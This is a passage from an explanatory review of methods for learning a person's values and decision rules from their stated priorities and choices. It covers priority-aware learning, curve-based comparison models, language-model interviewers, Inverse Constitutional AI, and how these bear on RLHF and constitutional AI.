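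In the pairs that differed only in distance, the restricted model gives the choice of the nearer recipient a probability of 61% instead of 75%. Yet it makes the eight choices together only 18% less probable than the best model does, so nobody would notice from the fit that the choices disagree with the condition. Researchers who impose such a condition should also fit the model without it and show the person both results.

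Flanigan and Si propose a more ambitious version, *priority-aware learning*, which also covers concerns about the whole pattern of decisions. The person first describes in words how the decision rule should and shouldn't behave. The researcher turns each priority into a formula that scores any decision rule. The person then compares candidate rules and explains their choices. If an explanation reveals a new priority, the researcher adds it and reinterprets all the earlier answers.

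For each pair, the formulas show how strongly each priority favours one candidate over the other. Call this the gap, positive if the priority favours the first candidate and negative if it favours the second. Then

difference = (weight 1 × gap 1) + (weight 2 × gap 2) + …

and the total is the same sum with every gap counted as positive. With the two thresholds from Flanigan and Si's model of indecision (t for the total, and k for the difference as a fraction of the total), each answer puts conditions on the weights:

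| Answer | What it implies about the weights |
|---|---|
| The first candidate | total ≥ t and difference ≥ k × total |
| The second candidate | total ≥ t and −difference ≥ k × total |
| Torn between them | total ≥ t and difference between −k × total and k × total |
| Indifferent | total < t |

The researcher knows the gaps, so only the weights are unknown. Each condition cuts off part of the weights' possible range along a straight line (or a flat surface, if there are more than two weights). Noisy answers require a Bayesian version of this method.

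The example of the two food parcels shows how knowing the person's priorities helps. When the person thought there was a 75% chance that the other parcel would go to their sister, an ordinary comparison model gave both parcels to the stranger. A researcher could do better by knowing that the person cares about equality and family, and by asking what they expected to happen to the other parcel. Equality favours the stranger by 0.5 and family favours the sister by 0.5, so naming the stranger both times means that equality has at least half of the weight. "One each" is the best rule whenever equality has more than a third of the weight, so the same answers now lead to one parcel each.

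In this example the person's rule and choices expressed the same values, and the conflict came from misreading the choices. Priority-aware learning can remove such conflicts. It does much less for our dispatcher, whose rule and choices imply different weights. The model learns its weights from the comparisons, so it would favour A whatever points the dispatcher had written down, unless their explanations led them to reconsider.

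Nobody has tried priority-aware learning on people, and Flanigan and Si say empirical study is needed on how to elicit the priorities. One difficulty is turning words into formulas. "Spread the food around" could mean the same amount for every pantry, the same amount for every client, or no pantry waiting longer than a month. Flanigan and Si suggest that the learner keep several interpretations open and ask further questions when the difference would affect a decision. The method is also limited to priorities whose weights can be learned from the comparisons, which excludes perfectly inseparable ones.

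### Models that learn a person's shortcuts

A comparison model can also learn something that looks like a rule without asking the person to state one. In the models by Cousins and colleagues that edit each feature before combining them, each edit is a curve. A candidate's score is

score = f₁(feature 1) + f₂(feature 2) + …

In this model, each f can be any curve that never switches between rising and falling, such as a step or a line that flattens out, whereas in a weighted sum every f is a straight line.

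Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few assumptions about how people choose. They assume that the order in which the candidates appear makes no difference, that the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C determine the probability of choosing A over C, and that the effect of changing two features can be worked out from the effects of changing each one. They also make a technical assumption that every probability between 0 and 1 occurs for some pair. A looser version allows one feature to change the curves of the others.

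The curves fitted to the answers of P4, a participant in the kidney studies, show that the difference between no dependents and one mattered much more to P4 than the difference between one and two. They also show that the years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents, and that past crimes hardly counted. A weighted sum fitted to the same answers showed that dependents and drinking were the most important features and that past crimes were not among them, but it couldn't show the threshold at one dependent or the interaction between dependents and years gained. The weighted sum predicted 76% of P4's test answers and the curves predicted 78%, a difference smaller than the variation between random splits of P4's answers.

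Average accuracy also improved little. For real participants, the curves were right about 90% of the time, practically the same as the weighted sum. For simulated people who used shortcuts, the curves raised accuracy by four points to 89%. A standard method for fitting smooth curves reached 88% for the simulated people, but only 87% and 84% for the real ones.

The main benefit is therefore that a person could read the model and compare it with their own rule. Any apparent conflict that arose only because a straight line can't represent a threshold would disappear. Other disagreements would remain, but the person could see which feature each one concerned. This benefit is still unproven, because Cousins and colleagues haven't tested whether people understand or trust the models learned from their choices.

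It is also unclear whether a model should copy people's shortcuts. When Keswani and colleagues interviewed people about kidney allocation, some ignored features to simplify a decision. A model that copies this habit will ignore those features in every future case, although a computer can handle them without the simplification. Ignoring a fourth dependent is worth copying if the person thinks three are enough to decide the matter, but not if they ignore it because six features are too many to keep in mind. The choices may look the same in both cases, so a researcher has to ask people why they ignored a feature.

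### Language models as interviewers

Asking people about their values takes time, and a language model can do some of the asking. In an early attempt, Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes (*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, 2023). Depending on the group, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented cases for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. GPT-4 then used the transcript or paragraph to predict the person's answers to new cases. The study had 388 participants and covered which articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

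People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding. The predictions were better than those from written paragraphs in most comparisons, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for the question about bread. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

One participant in the email task wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one that ended in ".edu", probably because they had not thought of universities when they wrote the rule. A model based only on the written rule would have rejected the address. An interviewer who asked about unusual cases might have found the gap within minutes.

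*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes an interview that alternates between judging cases and identifying the features that matter in them. A program selects a varied set of cases, and the person judges each one and explains why. A language model then lists the features the person seems to have used and suggests others they might consider. The person says which of these matter and, if their view has changed, judges the first cases again. Once they say their view is stable, the language model asks them about the cases where their answers are hardest to predict. It then judges new cases using the whole conversation as input.

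Of the 30 participants, 21 judged whether a character in an apple-picking game behaved respectfully, and nine judged dilemmas from the Moral Machine. The predictions were 9% to 12% more accurate than those of a version without the discussion of features. To save time, participants went through each stage only once, so the studies don't show whether people's views settle after several rounds. Participants judged the test cases after the discussion, which may have changed their answers. A model given the discussion would then predict those answers better, which could explain some of the gain. Li and colleagues found no sign that their interviews changed people's judgments, but they compared the averages of different groups, which can stay the same even if individuals change their minds in opposite directions.

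The interview lets people notice and resolve conflicts in what they say. But a contradiction that nobody points out stays in the transcript, and the language model has to resolve it each time it judges a case. Unlike a list of weights, the transcript doesn't show how. A longer transcript won't necessarily improve predictions. In the heart study by Zilberstein and colleagues, people's written explanations didn't help language models beat a weighted sum.

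### Turning choices into written principles

A language model can also translate a person's choices into a rule they can read. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method of the same name, in which a language model takes one choice between two texts at a time and generates principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair, and labels which text it favours or marks it as not relevant. The algorithm discards principles that rarely apply or don't help to reproduce the choices, and ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong. The top few form the "constitution".

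Findeis and colleagues tested whether such a list captures real information by reversing people's choices between texts, so that the choices contradicted what language models normally favour. With principles derived from 65 reversed choices, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of another 65, compared with 27% without the principles. The evidence for individuals is much weaker, because the researchers derived three principles for each of two people from only 9 and 12 choices, and had no further choices to test them on.

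A list of principles can leave out how heavily a person weighs each one, as our dispatcher's case shows. Suppose the dispatcher always chooses as the learned model would, and that travel times and poverty rates are evenly distributed and independent of each other. "Choose the nearer recipient" would match 90% of these choices, and "choose the recipient in the poorer district" would match 60%. If the dispatcher always followed the written rule instead, the figures would be 65% and 85%. Both principles match more than half of the choices in each case, so two people with opposite priorities could get the same two principles, in a different order.

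The list also doesn't specify how many minutes of driving outweigh how much poverty. When one recipient is nearer and the other is in a poorer district, the list doesn't settle the choice, so the language model has to. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that the principles can be ambiguous or contradictory, and that the model has room to interpret them. The model's interpretation would then determine who gets the food, and the dispatcher's conflict between distance and poverty would be hidden.

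Findeis and colleagues also warn that different lists can fit the same choices equally well, and that a good fit doesn't prove the person used those principles. A list like this is more useful as a draft for the person to correct. The dispatcher might read "choose the nearer recipient" at the top of the list, object to it, and review the cases it was inferred from.

### Principles and comparisons in the training of AI systems

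Developers of language models use both kinds of evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a model learns to predict their choices, and training then rewards the responses that this model scores highly. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses according to written principles. Choices and principles can conflict, as the dispatcher's models do. In two large collections of human choices, Findeis and colleagues found that about 57% of the time people favoured the response that a language model judged overly long, though hardly anyone would write "prefer overly long responses" as a principle.

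Ghafouri and colleagues question whether the answers used in training express settled values. When they left out the least consistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this change may have occurred because the remaining raters held different opinions, not because careless answers were removed. Ghafouri and colleagues think the same question arises for constitutional AI. It also applies to our dispatcher, who may have made up both the 10 and 20 points and the choice of A on the spot. Combining two improvised answers doesn't produce a considered one, so researchers should first check whether the person would give each answer again.
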